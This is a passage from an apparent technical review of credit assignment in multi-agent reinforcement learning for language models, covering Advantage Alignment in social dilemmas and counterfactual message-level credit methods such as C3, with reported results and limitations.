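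Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that accounts for how a partner will respond. An advantage is how much better things went than the baseline. If Aₜ is the agent's advantage in round t and Bₜ is its partner's, the agent's action gets the credit

Cₜ = Aₜ + βγBₜ Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ

If the agent has recently done well, the sum is positive and the algorithm reinforces actions that help the partner. If the agent has done badly, the algorithm reinforces actions that hurt the partner, so the agent learns to reciprocate. For example, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used in the prisoner's dilemma, suppose cooperating now gives the agent an advantage of −1 and its partner +3. If there has been one earlier round and the agent's advantage in it was +2, the credit for cooperating is −1 + 2.43 = 1.43. If that advantage was −2, the credit is −3.43.

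This method changes the learner but not the payoffs. The derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose the actions that maximize its own return, so the extra term estimates a benefit of cooperating that ordinary learning leaves out.

The advantages come from a group-relative baseline. The algorithm plays K games with the same random seed, which means that the players get the same hands or item values in all of them. The agent's advantage from round t of game k is

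Aₖ,ₜ = Gₖ,ₜ − 1/(K − 1) × Σₘ≠ₖ Gₘ,ₜ

where G is the discounted return from that round onwards. The baseline thus compares the rest of one game with the rest of the other games in which the players had the same luck. In Trust-and-Split, a pair that cooperates perfectly earns 100 points for whoever has the winning hand and nothing for the other. If each hand is a fair draw, luck alone gives an agent's ten-round total a standard deviation of about 158. Comparing games with the same hands removes this noise.

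The baseline doesn't remove the noise from what the players say and do. By round six, a betrayal may have happened in one game but not in another, so the baseline compares returns from different situations. Starting several new games from every round would give a fairer comparison but take much more compute.

The table shows the average points per round when agents played against agents trained in the same way.

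| Game | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Advantage Alignment | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.0 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Dividing items | 82.5 | 109.8 | about 128 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 |

In Trust-and-Split, agents needed both the same-seed baseline, which reduces noise, and the alignment term to learn to cooperate. With both, they earned 41.3 points. With only the baseline, they became greedy and earned 29.0, little more than the greedy agents did. With only the alignment term, they learned almost nothing and earned 27.0. In the item game, leaving out the baseline made little difference, perhaps because the items always had the same total value for both players, so the results depended less on luck.

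When both agents instead learned from the sum of their rewards, they earned 49.9 points with each other in Trust-and-Split, but against a greedy agent they earned 17.5 and it earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment did much better against the greedy agent, earning 26.2 to its 30.0. A new model that learned by playing against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a real competitor is unlikely to provide.

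### Teams with a shared goal

When a team shares one reward, more accurate credit helps every agent work towards the same goal, but most training methods for such teams don't identify which message helped. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) tagged a selection of 84 works and found 23 that assign rewards or credit to whole agents. Only two assign them to individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened with a different message.

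*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* assigns credit to whole agents. A Thinker writes reasoning that a Solver uses to answer a mathematics problem. The Thinker's credit is a form of difference reward. It equals the team's result minus the result the Solver gets alone, so the Thinker gets nothing if the Solver would have been right anyway.

On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, this improved on a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four different models under GRPO. Those gains amount to only 5 to 11 problems and come from single training runs. Results elsewhere were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45.0% on a set of competition problems.

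*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3, a method for assigning credit to single messages. C3 returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, samples several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team continue from each one to the end. An alternative's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives. C3 compares messages that follow exactly the same history, unlike the same-seed baseline.

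To check the credits, Chen and colleagues ran each alternative 16 more times and ranked the alternatives by their average reward. C3's ranking, based on four runs per alternative, correlated at 0.69 with this reference ranking. Two separate reference rankings correlated with each other at 0.73, so C3 came close to the best score possible. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29.

In five training runs per method, with answers limited to 512 tokens, a two-agent team solved 82.8% of the MATH500 problems with C3, 74.5% when all messages shared one score, and 69.3% with a critic. In a single run with a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved the starting model by an average of 2.3 points across four benchmarks, compared with 1.2 for the critic. Some of the larger gain at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to answer briefly.

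Chen and colleagues also measured how credit estimates become less reliable in longer chains of agents. They split the re-runs of each opening message in half and checked whether the two halves gave the same ranking of the alternatives. The correlation between halves was 0.64 for a chain of two agents and 0.01 for a chain of ten. The noise variance of the estimates roughly doubled, from 0.023 to 0.049, while the signal variance fell from 0.077 to 0.003 because the first agent's wording hardly affected the final answer in the longer chain. Matching the reliability of the two-agent chain would take roughly a hundred re-runs per alternative in each half, instead of two.

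In a negotiation, C3 would measure each message's benefit to its sender just as accurately. Used alone, it would probably teach agents to be greedy, as ordinary reinforcement learning did in Trust-and-Split, but faster.

The method also requires a complete record of everything that affects what happens next. A conversation with a person can't meet this requirement, because nobody can return the person to the middle of the conversation and try a different sentence. Two language models talking in SOTOPIA could meet it, so researchers could check GPT-4o's ratings of single utterances by replacing an utterance and rerunning the conversation from that point, although a judge would still have to score how it ended.
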